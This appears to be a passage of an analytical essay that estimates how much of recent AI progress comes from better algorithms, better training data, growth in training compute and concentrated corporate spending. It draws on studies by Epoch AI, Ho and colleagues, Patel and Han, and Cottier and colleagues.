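*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. Each benchmark has a difficulty, and a model whose capability equals that difficulty should score 50%. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. The next step is to fit

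capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much compute helps and b measures the quality of a model's algorithms and data. The three generations of Llama models give an average k of 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives the rise in log compute that would have had the same effect, and converting back from logarithms gives about 6× a year.

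By these figures, capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms and data contributed 0.297 of that, or 54%. That supports the view that algorithms matter at least as much as compute. But the analysis puts this contribution anywhere from roughly 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so the share could be between about 18% and 91%.

Most of the uncertainty comes from k. If extra compute helps less, more of the improvement must come from algorithms. The first two Llama generations imply gains of 5× and 4× a year, while the third, Llama 3.1, implies 20×. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does not explain the difference, and treats the Llama 3.1 result with more suspicion. The estimate of how much compute helps rests on only twelve models, four from each generation.

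Other ways of using the same data give higher rates. Following the models with the best algorithms at each date, rather than the most capable models, gives about 9× a year. Epoch AI's essay lists two more results from the same work. An ordinary regression gives 20×, with a 95% interval of 7× to 40×, and a method called "direct observation" gives about 10×, with individual estimates from 2× to 400×.

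GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it scores 0.56 units higher on the same scale, about as much as the frontier normally gains in a year. Some of the improvement comes from reasoning, which uses extra compute each time the model answers, so the comparison does not show that better methods alone produced the gain.

Aaron Scher (2025), whose figures appear in Epoch AI's list, estimated an even faster rate by tracking the least compute anyone had used to reach a given level of capability. The median result was 16× a year, and Scher's overall guess was 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. This method measures catch-up progress, meaning the fall in the compute needed to reach a level that someone has already attained. Developers who are catching up know that the level is achievable and can sometimes train on the outputs of the model that reached it first, so this rate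 could be much higher than the rate at which better methods advance the frontier.

The estimate of 3.5× a year from METR's time horizons is at the lower end. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to estimate how the length of tasks a model can complete changes when compute increases and methods stay the same. A 1% increase in compute raises that length by about 0.45%. Between 2019 and 2025 the length doubled roughly every seven months, which would have required effective compute to grow about 14× a year. If algorithms account for 3.5× of that growth, actual compute accounts for about 3.9×, which puts algorithms' share at 48%. This estimate has the advantage of including post-training, which Ho and colleagues' 2024 study left out, but it depends on only two model families.

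Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, reviewed these results in the February 2026 Epoch AI essay. Ho's best guess, including post-training, was 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Ho presents this as a personal judgement that could easily shift, rather than a calculation.

### What the uncertainty does to the shares

The table shows each estimate as a share of log growth in effective compute, assuming that actual training compute grows 5× a year.

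| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range | Algorithms' share | Share across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8× | 1.5× to 64× | 39% | 20% to 72% |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5× | 2× to 37× | 44% | 30% to 69% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 1× to 50× | 53% | 0% to 71% |
| Anson Ho's best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× | 59% | 30% to 71% |
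| Scher's guess | 20× | 2× to 200× | 65% | 30% to 77% |

Compute accounts for the progress that algorithms do not. Its share is 70% if algorithmic efficiency doubles every year, 41% if it grows 10× a year and 29% if it grows 50×. Anson Ho's interval alone includes both a clear lead for compute and a clear lead for algorithms.

The ranges are not strictly comparable, since some are statistical intervals, one is the spread across three Llama generations and two are personal judgements. But all of them include 5×, the rate at which algorithms and compute would have contributed equally, so no single estimate is enough to determine which contributed more. The central figures do suggest that algorithms contributed a lot, and their share would be below 20% only if the rate were near the bottom of nearly every range.

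If the uncertainty in Ho's guess is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the guess implies roughly a 70% chance that efficiency has been growing faster than 5× a year. That is moderate support for the claim that algorithms contribute at least as much as compute. However, the calculation does not adjust the estimates behind the guess, which may have biases that the intervals do not include.

### Whether better methods and more compute go together

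Ho and colleagues (2024) fitted an equation in which all developers have the same algorithms in any given year, but some companies have better methods than others. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that these differences bias the result if they are related to how much compute or data a developer uses. Whitfill works through the case of data, but the same argument applies to model size.

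If the developers with the most data also have the best algorithms, perhaps because both depend on good engineers, their models do better for two reasons, but the equation accounts for only the data. Data then looks more powerful than it is, which leaves less of the improvement to attribute to algorithms, so the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. The bias can also run the other way. A company with excellent algorithms may be able to release the best model with a modest amount of data and have no reason to collect more. Data would then look less useful than it is, and the estimate of algorithmic progress would be too high.

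Whitfill ran simulations with the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' study, setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. When better algorithms went with more data, at a correlation of 0.5, the estimated rate was only 16.5%. When they went with less data, at a correlation of −0.5, it was 93%. The exact numbers depend on how much developers are assumed to differ.

Whitfill thinks the direction of the bias is hard to know in advance, but one comparison suggests that the rate of algorithmic progress is overestimated. The exponent β, which measures the benefit of more data, is about 0.37 in experiments that train many models with the same algorithms, but Ho and colleagues' estimate from published models is about 0.04. Since the rate of algorithmic progress is b divided by β, a β nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high.

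That correction applies to the logarithmic growth rate, so if it held for the whole estimate, it would reduce a gain of 2.8× a year to about 1.12×. With compute growing 5× a year, compute's share of progress would then be 93%. In the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of the 2024 study.

There are good reasons to doubt the factor of nine. Whitfill calls it a first-pass estimate and notes that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. Some of the difference may also come from E, the irreducible part of the loss. Ho and colleagues left E out of most of the equations they tried because their data could not determine it well. Without E, matching a loss that is levelling off requires a smaller β. It also requires a smaller b, so the ratio between them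 changes much less than β does. Ho and colleagues report that including E made no practical difference to their estimated halving times.

Newer studies also avoid part of the problem. Measuring the effect of compute within one family of models keeps a developer's better methods from being counted as an effect of compute. The two estimates that use this approach are 6× and 3.5× a year, far above 1.12×. The regression by Mertens and colleagues on 809 models, which gives each developer its own level of efficiency, also finds about 3.5× a year. These results make a ninefold overestimate unlikely, although each has a wide margin of error.

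### Separating the effect of compute from the effect of time

Compute and algorithms have improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate even if every developer uses the same methods. If every model released in a given year used the same compute, and that amount grew by exactly 5× each year, an equation that attributed all progress to compute would fit the results just as well as one that attributed half of it to algorithms. In practice, models from the same year differ in size, which helps researchers distinguish the two causes, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation in their data still makes this difficult.

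Comparing models within a family helps here too, but the sample is much smaller. Generalizing from a few Llama models to the whole industry also assumes that extra compute is equally useful to everyone, whether they use old methods or new ones.

That last assumption may be wrong. If newer algorithms save more compute in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, part of the residual depends on how much compute developers have. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore treats the usual equation, in which capability equals algorithmic quality times training compute, as misspecified. It describes an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only when there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, a high rate of algorithmic progress measured while compute was growing would be weak evidence of what better algorithms could do without more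 compute.

### Small samples and benchmark scores

Estimates that track the least compute needed for a given capability often rely on only a handful of models, so one unusual pair can distort the result. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performs about equally well, but it used around one-fifth as much compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to 5¹², or more than 200 million times, in a year. Epoch AI's essay mentions another estimate of 30,000× a year. Nobody believes these numbers, and using the median across many capability levels reduces their influence, but Ho admits that they weaken confidence in the method.

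Ho's main reply is that different methods all give gains of several times a year, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Comparisons between individual models give similar results. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, from 2020, but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho calculates that this is equivalent to a gain of 2× to 5× a year. This agreement is reassuring, but the estimates are not fully independent. Several use compute figures collected by Epoch AI, and nearly all of them compare models that developers chose to build for their own reasons. If researchers miscount compute, or leave out the compute used for a stronger teacher model, many of the estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

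Developers may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which would raise scores faster than usefulness and inflate the estimates of algorithmic progress. Ho expects the true rate to be slightly lower than estimated for this reason, because models that improve on benchmarks usually improve on other tasks too. The 2024 study faced a related problem, since researchers may have chosen increasingly favourable ways of measuring their models. Ho and colleagues think the improvements they found were too large for this to explain.

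The size of the implied gains is harder to accept. DeepSeek released V3 almost six years after OpenAI released GPT-2. At 10× a year, V3's methods would have to be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two models do not look very different as algorithms. Ho and colleagues similarly doubted their 22,000-fold estimate for 2014 to 2023, because no comparison in their data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho suggests that the estimates are so large partly because the benefits of a few innovations grow with scale, and partly because developers now train on much better data, which the estimates count as better algorithms.

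## The view that better training data explains much of the progress

Some researchers think that much of what others call algorithmic progress is really the result of better training data. They say companies have kept roughly the same training methods for several years but have trained their models on much better data. In *Back to the future*, a lecture at Stanford University, Hashimoto says data is central to recent advances in pretraining, instruction-following and reasoning.

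### Why data quality counts as algorithmic progress

In the scaling law, the data term B/D^β depends on the quantity of data, D, but not on its quality. Suppose a developer finds a filter that makes each token as useful as two unfiltered tokens. The data term then falls to B/(2D)^β, a drop of about 23% if β is 0.37, as in controlled experiments. The number of tokens and the training compute haven't changed. Ho and colleagues' equation would count that drop as algorithmic progress.

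Studies that estimate data's contribution separately usually measure only its quantity. For example, Erdil and Besiroglu attribute 12% of the progress from AlexNet to ViT-H/14 to data, but that figure reflects the number of images, not how well they were chosen or labelled.

### Millidge's argument

Epoch AI's essay on software progress credits Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, with the best argument for the view. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Millidge (2025) first argues that from 2022 to 2024 companies mostly enlarged their models and datasets and improved the data, while the core training methods stayed essentially the same. The main exceptions are reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, and mid-training, an extra stage between pretraining and post-training. Both depend heavily on having the right data. Millidge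 bases this on experience in the field and doesn't measure how much each change contributed.

Over the same years developers moved from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed web text and synthetic data, which other models have written. Millidge compares Llama 2 with Qwen3, a later family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Millidge considers their architectures and training setups practically identical, but Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, and it performs far better. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality, because Qwen3's datasets are also bigger, as Millidge acknowledges, and training on more tokens takes more compute. Models of the same size and training compute make a cleaner comparison, and Millidge says that these have also improved substantially, citing Microsoft's Phi series of small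 models.

Much of the new data also resembles the tests. Millidge likens the resulting gains to the Flynn effect, the long rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century. A model trained on huge numbers of exam-style questions will do better in exams, even if the exact questions were not in its training data. Llama 2 would probably answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than Qwen3, but no benchmark covers those. The data's resemblance to the tests helps explain why scores rose so fast, but it also makes the rise less impressive, because some of the improvement may not extend beyond the kinds of task that developers targeted.

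Millidge's remaining evidence is what companies pay for data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and Millidge believes most of it came from the big AI laboratories. According to the Epoch AI essay, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. Spending on that scale suggests that companies expect data to help. But they spend much more on compute, so by the same reasoning compute would have contributed more to progress.

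Millidge also proposed training models with 2022 and 2025 recipes on each year's data, using the same compute, to separate the effect of the data from that of the recipe. Millidge expected most of the gains to come from the datasets.

### Training old and new recipes on old and new data

Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe and one public dataset. A recipe covers the architecture, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the parameters' starting values and other settings. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

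The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Newer datasets such as UltraFineWeb draw on scrapes of the whole web and use more sophisticated filters to select pages. One such filter is a classifier trained to predict which text will improve a model.

Patel and Han trained combinations of these recipes and datasets with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each. They scored the models on OLMES, a group of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests, and repeated runs with different random starting points because the scores were noisy. At the largest budget, switching to the newer data had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, and switching to the newer recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much.

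Patel and Han describe this as 3.24 times more gain from data (12 divided by 3.7). On a logarithmic scale, data's lead is smaller, roughly two to one. The table converts the gains to yearly rates and adds training compute at its usual growth of 5× a year.

| Source of the gain | Gain over six years | Gain per year | Share without compute | Share with compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 12× | 1.5× | 66% | 18% |
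| Recipes | 3.7× | 1.2× | 34% | 10% |
| Training compute | 15,625× | 5× | – | 72% |

If these rates applied to the largest models, better data would have contributed more than better algorithms but much less than compute. Data and recipes together improve efficiency by about 1.9× a year, which is slower than the 2.8× to 20× in most estimates for language models. The experiment covers only pretraining, so it leaves out gains from post-training. It also starts after the transformer had replaced older network designs, a change that Gundlach and colleagues consider the largest algorithmic gain of the period they studied.

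The split in credit between data and recipes doesn't seem to depend much on which is introduced first. Adding the separate effects of the recipe and the dataset explains 88% of the variance in scores, so a new recipe brought much the same benefit whatever the dataset, at least for models this small.

### Whether the result holds for larger models

GPT-4 took about two million times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest runs. Patel and Han think that research on models has mainly made larger training runs possible, rather than making small ones more efficient. As models and chip clusters grow, training can become unstable or very slow, or run out of memory. A method that prevents these failures in a very large run may bring no measurable gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the 3.7-fold figure probably leaves out much of what this research achieved.

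*Physics of Language Models* (2026), a study of an architectural component called Canon layers, supports this concern. It warns that differences between carefully tuned architectures can nearly disappear in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Training a model of that size takes nearly 80 times the compute of Patel and Han's largest runs. Tuning also matters. The study's standard 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 2.5 points higher than a baseline that Nvidia had trained on the same data with the same budget. If one year's recipe suits small models better than another's, a comparison of the two recipes will partly measure the tuning.

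The figure for data could be wrong in either direction. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit from careful selection, while Patel and Han suggest that a large model may learn more from a bigger collection even if much of it is junk. Strict filtering also leaves less text to train on. If a filter keeps a tenth of a 20-trillion-token collection, a developer who wants to train on 20 trillion tokens must use the remaining 2 trillion ten times. Patel and Han cite evidence that dozens of passes over the same data give worse results than a larger dataset of lower average quality. The problem is greater at the frontier. Because smaller models trained for longer are cheaper to run, companies there train on up to 100 times more text than would make the best use of training compute.

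On the other hand, the small runs don't measure the benefit of the new datasets' larger size. At the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText has that much text. To match DeepSeek V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens, a developer would have to go through OpenWebText more than 1,600 times. The 12-fold gain therefore mostly reflects data quality, and a frontier developer limited to OpenWebText would have lost much more.

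Gundlach and colleagues describe an earlier study with larger models, DataComp-LM (2024), in which Jeffrey Li and colleagues compared how efficiently models learned from older and newer web datasets. The training runs used 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. Most of the older datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. Li and colleagues claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset, DCLM-Baseline.

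These runs used 10 to 1,000 times more compute than Patel and Han's largest, so big gains from better data are probably not limited to tiny models. But the tenfold figure comes from the people who built the dataset, and the narrow spread among older datasets suggests that web data did not improve steadily from year to year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes guesses that better data gave an eightfold gain between GPT-2 and nanochat, a recent small model. He offered this figure as one way to account for the fall in training cost, so its closeness to the other two adds little support for them.

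### Synthetic data and distillation

None of these comparisons shows how far developers can extend their data by having models write more of it. Patel and Han did not investigate this question, which they consider crucial because the supply of human text on the internet is limited.

Synthetic data works best where checking an answer is easier than finding it. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, developers have used it fairly effectively in mathematics and coding. A model produces many problems and solutions, the developer keeps the ones that pass a check, and the next model trains on them. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* similarly describes reinforcement learning as using a lot of compute to find good data. In both cases, getting the data takes compute that the formula 6 × parameters × tokens leaves out, so part of data's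 apparent contribution comes from compute.

Distillation raises the same problem more sharply. Usually, a large teacher model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and a smaller student model learns to reproduce those probabilities. The student learns more from these probabilities than it would from a single correct answer, because they also show which wrong answers are nearly right.

The Epoch AI essay gives the example of DistilBERT, a student of Google's language model BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capability with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% as much compute as training BERT. But nobody could have trained DistilBERT without BERT, and training both took 3% more compute than training BERT alone. The apparent 33-fold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

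A fair estimate of the compute saving depends on how many students share the teacher. With ten students, each would account for 10 of BERT's 100 units plus 3 of its own, so the saving would be nearly eightfold. Even the 33-fold figure isn't a compute-equivalent gain, because the two models don't perform equally well. BERT's original method might reach 97% of BERT's capability with well under 100 units.

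Leaving out the teacher's compute can also create the appearance of steady progress in algorithms or data. Suppose a company trains a small model every year with the same compute and distillation method, but uses 5× more compute each year to train the teacher. The small models will probably keep improving because the teacher does. A study that counts only the small models' compute would attribute the improvement to better algorithms or data, even though only the teacher's compute changed.

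Better training data has its largest effect on estimates of catch-up progress. Transformer reports that smaller companies can in effect multiply their compute severalfold by training on stronger models' outputs, and that Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing so illicitly.

Dwarkesh Podcast treats rivals' fast catch-up as evidence that data drives progress. It cites an Epoch AI finding that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. A rival can collect a model's answers through its public interface but can't copy its training tricks that way, so if the tricks mattered most, catching up should be harder. This argument is reasonable for followers but applies less to leaders. A strong model's answers reflect the compute and methods that went into it as well as its data, so a rival who copies them benefits from all three. Methods also spread through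 published papers and researchers who change jobs.

### Loss and benchmarks can disagree

Whether better data seems important depends on how one measures performance. Many studies use the loss, L, or perplexity, which is e^L. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Perplexity works well for comparing two architectures trained on the same text, but not for comparing datasets. A model trained mostly on code will predict code better than novels, so the ranking of two datasets can change with the text used for the test. Patel and Han used benchmarks for this reason.

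OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that all developers should report perplexity, but it acknowledges that developers with different training data and test sets are hard to compare. On OpenAI's main test set, which is the company's internal code, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since fallen below 0.8. OpenAI also acknowledges that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, because of what those models were trained on.

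*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on the proposal, adds that the result depends on how a model divides text into tokens. It notes that GPT-5.2 had much the same perplexity as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and concludes that OpenAI's progress between the two models came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. A change in how OpenAI's models divide text may have distorted that comparison, but large gains in usefulness can clearly leave perplexity almost unchanged.

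Byrnes says that better data almost certainly improves the best models' benchmark scores and practical usefulness, but perhaps not their perplexity. If so, Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.8× a year, which is based on loss, may include little of the progress from data. Estimates based on benchmarks are mostly higher, as expected if better data improved benchmark scores more than loss. But they also cover newer models and use different methods, so the difference only weakly supports the view that better data explains much of the progress.

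Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction of progress from 2012 to 2023 gives a rough upper limit for data's effect on loss. They attribute a 3,360-fold gain to specific innovations in algorithms, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained in Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold total. Better data is one possible explanation for the remainder, along with better tokenizers, smaller innovations and errors in Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation. If data explained all of it, data's share of the total gain would be 19% on a logarithmic scale. But this limit is loose. When they varied one important assumption by 25%, their reconstructed total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, so the remainder could be as large as 45-fold or could disappear.

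Some readers took this work as support for Millidge. One of its co-authors replied, in an online discussion of Millidge's essay, that the team does not claim that data fills the gap or explains broader improvements in capability. The team measured progress by loss, and the co-author said that how loss relates to performance on other tasks is not well understood.

Benchmarks avoid the problem with perplexity, but they overstate data's contribution if companies buy data for the skills that benchmarks test. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Millidge takes seriously the possibility that AI will become extremely good at whatever people put into a benchmark or training environment but keep failing to apply those skills in the real world. He thinks this is unlikely, because models already apply some of what they learn in reinforcement learning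 to other tasks. Patel and Han's tests don't settle the matter, because they use multiple-choice questions, which newer datasets might favour.

### Fast progress without distillation

The Epoch AI essay reports that some studies tried to exclude models that rely on synthetic data and distillation and still found very fast progress, which would be surprising if those techniques were responsible for most of the measured gains. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to Byrnes, also cites a gain made without either technique on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. That gain was equivalent to using more than ten times the compute. Byrnes answered that, if anything, the comparison slightly favours data over algorithms as the explanation, partly because one of the better models, DeepMind's Gopher, was older than the ones it beat.

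These results are evidence against the idea that distillation and synthetic data explain nearly all of the progress. They are much weaker evidence against the broader view that better training data explains much of it, because a model can benefit from careful filtering without learning from another model's outputs. Excluding the right models is also difficult when companies don't disclose their training data and web pages increasingly contain model-written text.

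The Epoch AI essay also has an argument in favour of data. In the year before February 2026, models improved a good deal although training compute grew little. Innovations that help only as compute grows can't easily explain that. Better data can, and so can better post-training, which itself often depends on better data.

### Whether breakthroughs wait for datasets

An older argument for the importance of data comes from the timing of breakthroughs. In 2016 the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross looked at six well-known advances in AI and found that they came on average about 18 years after someone proposed the main algorithm, but less than three years after the main dataset became available. This suggested that a lack of data had delayed the advances.

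However, six examples chosen with hindsight are weak evidence. The list leaves out datasets that led to no breakthrough, and choosing the main algorithm and dataset for each breakthrough is a matter of judgment. Researchers also tend to build a dataset when a task begins to look feasible, so the gap between dataset and breakthrough would be short even if data had never been the obstacle. The long delay between algorithm and breakthrough could also have been due to a lack of compute. AlexNet, which was trained on more than a million photographs, was a convolutional network, a type that dates from the 1980s, when no computer could have trained one on that many images.

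## The view that concentrated corporate funding lies behind the other inputs

Epoch AI estimates that researchers at the University of Toronto used about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train AlexNet in 2012. xAI used about a billion times as much to train Grok 4, which it released in 2025. According to the funding view, the most important change in between was that a few companies became willing to pay for known methods on a very large scale.

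OpenAI's GPT models are the clearest example. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, after training it with about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. OpenAI adopted the design and used about 100 times more compute for GPT-2 than for GPT-1, 160 times more for GPT-3 than for GPT-2, and 70 times more for GPT-4 than for GPT-3. Compute therefore grew more than a million-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-4, in under five years. Google had invented the design and was much richer than OpenAI, so the argument has to be about willingness to spend as well as wealth. The example doesn't isolate the effect of funding, because OpenAI also improved its methods and data over the same period.

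### Spending and cheaper hardware

A developer can get more training compute by spending more or by getting more operations per dollar. Longer training runs count as spending, since using a cluster for six months costs about twice as much as using it for three. If training compute grows 5× a year and operations per dollar grow 1.3×, spending must grow 5/1.3, or about 3.8×. Spending then accounts for (ln 5 − ln 1.3)/ln 5 = 1.35/1.61, or 84%, of the log growth in compute.

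The 1.3× figure, from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), is a historical average, and hardware has recently become cheaper faster than that. Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them, and found that performance per dollar rose about 1.49× a year. Using that rate reduces spending's share to 75%, or to between 69% and 81% across the estimate's 90% interval. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

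Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the speed of the chips used for the largest training runs has grown 1.41× a year, the number of chips 1.69× and the length of the runs 1.53×. On a logarithmic scale, more chips and longer runs account for about 73% of the growth in training compute. Some of the gain from faster chips should also be counted under spending, because faster chips cost more. Nvidia's GB300 is about 200 times as powerful as its P100 from 2016, but costs about 5.5 times as much.

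A company can double the length of a training run without buying a bigger cluster, but Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer would do better to wait for newer chips and methods. It expects frontier models to reach that limit around 2027. After that, companies would have to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

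### What training runs cost

These splits rely on spending inferred from compute and hardware prices. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates spending directly for 41 models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out. It starts with the price of the chips, servers and networking, and reduces that price by about 28% for each year since the chips became available. It then counts the value the hardware lost during each training run and adds the cost of electricity. By this method, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, although the hardware cost about $800 million to buy.

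Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training frontier models grew 2.4× a year from 2016 to 2023, with a 90% interval of 2.0× to 2.9×. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a growth rate of 3.5× a year. The table compares the direct estimates with the inferred ones.

| Basis | Growth in compute | Growth in operations per dollar | Growth in spending | Spending's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
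| Historical hardware prices | 5× | 1.3× | 3.8× (inferred) | 84% |
| Chips sold from 2023 to 2025 | 5× | 1.49× | 3.4× (inferred) | 75% |
| Epoch AI's current cost trend | 5× | 1.43× (inferred) | 3.5× | 78% |
| Cottier and colleagues | 4.2× | 1.7× (inferred) | 2.4× | 61% |

The 61% figure doesn't match the others. It combines the cost trend with a growth rate for compute from a slightly different set of models and years, which could explain some of the gap. A bigger reason is probably the change in number formats. Cottier and colleagues assumed that hardware improved by about 1.38× a year, but that rate applies to calculations with 32-bit numbers. Over the same years developers moved to shorter formats, which let a chip do many more operations per second, so the true gain per dollar was larger. The researchers also had to estimate the cost of Google's in-house chips, because Google did not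 sell them to other companies at the time. Without the models trained on those chips, cost grows by 3.0× a year, which would put spending's share at 77% with the same 4.2× growth in compute.

Spending therefore explains most of the growth in training compute, probably about three-quarters. If algorithms improve 3× a year, as in the earlier example, effective compute grows 15× a year. On a log scale, spending on training runs then accounts for 46% of that growth, cheaper hardware for 13% and algorithms for 41%.

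Spending on single training runs may have grown more slowly since GPT-4. In *The price of the frontier*, the writer Dror Poleg uses Epoch AI's data to track the record cost of a training run. By July 2026 the record was roughly ten times GPT-4's cost, which means growth of about 2× a year. At 3.5× a year, it would have been about 65 times GPT-4's cost. The data may be missing some expensive runs, because Epoch AI has little information on closed models released after early 2025. But a slowdown would fit the evidence that companies held back from much larger training runs for two years after GPT-4 and spent more on other things.

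### What else the money buys

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the total development cost of four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. With pay in company shares included, research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of that cost, computing hardware for 47% to 64%, and electricity for only 2% to 6%. The number of credited contributors rose from 25 for GPT-3 to 284 for GPT-4, while the hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million. The staff cost estimates are rough because the researchers had to guess from lists of contributors how much time each person spent on the project.

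They also assumed that a whole project uses between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as the final run. Company-wide budgets suggest a much larger multiple. Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only 9.6% of that went to final training runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

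Denain and Wu checked this against two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's research compute budget and 12.3% of Z.ai's. These percentages are estimates, because Denain and Wu had to convert each model's FLOP into dollars. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of operations is smaller than their share of spending. Even so, all three companies spent most of their research compute budget on something other than the models they released.

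Epoch AI has also compiled fuller budgets for three companies:

| Company and period | Total expenses | R&D compute | Compute for serving users | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | 42% | 28% | 30%, including other costs | – |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $314 million | 45% | 12% | 15% | 27% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $312 million | 59% | 3% | 23% | 15% |

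The Anthropic figures come from press reports and are less certain than the other two companies' published accounts. None of the budgets lists data purchases separately. If Anthropic's figures are right, its data purchases and all its salaries in 2025 had to be paid from the $2.9 billion left after compute. Compute was therefore by far the largest direct expense, although some of it was used to produce data.

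Not all of the growth in these budgets goes into better models. OpenAI's spending on compute rose from about $6.8 billion in 2024 to a reported $16 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users. Research compute would then have cost about $8 billion, 1.6 times as much as in 2024, while total compute spending grew 2.4-fold. Using total spending to measure research funding would therefore overstate how quickly research funding grew.

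### Capital spending and concentration

Much larger sums go into data centres. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected AI capital spending at nearly $700 billion in 2026. Epoch AI says these companies have been increasing capital spending by about 70% a year, which implies a little over $400 billion in 2025.

Developers' own spending plans have grown even faster. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computers from the cloud companies, so adding these figures to the cloud companies' capital spending would count many of the same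 chips twice.

Capital spending is a poor measure of what goes into frontier models. Some of it pays for power contracts and leases on data centres that are not yet running, and many of the working chips are used for other jobs, such as selecting content for Instagram. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the five best-equipped AI developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) used the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. The world had the equivalent of between 12 and 16 million in operation, depending on how long new chips take to install. The five developers therefore used between 38% and 51% of the world's AI compute, including what they used to serve customers.

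Companies dominate the development of leading models much more completely. Universities and research institutes developed 16 of the 18 models from 2010 to 2012 in Epoch AI's list of notable models with known training compute. Companies developed or helped develop all 22 from January to September 2025, and only two of these are also credited to universities. The list favours large models, so it understates the amount of research that universities still do, but it shows who can afford to build the largest systems. The 22 models come from 13 companies in the United States, China and South Korea, so development is less concentrated than the phrase "a few companies" suggests.

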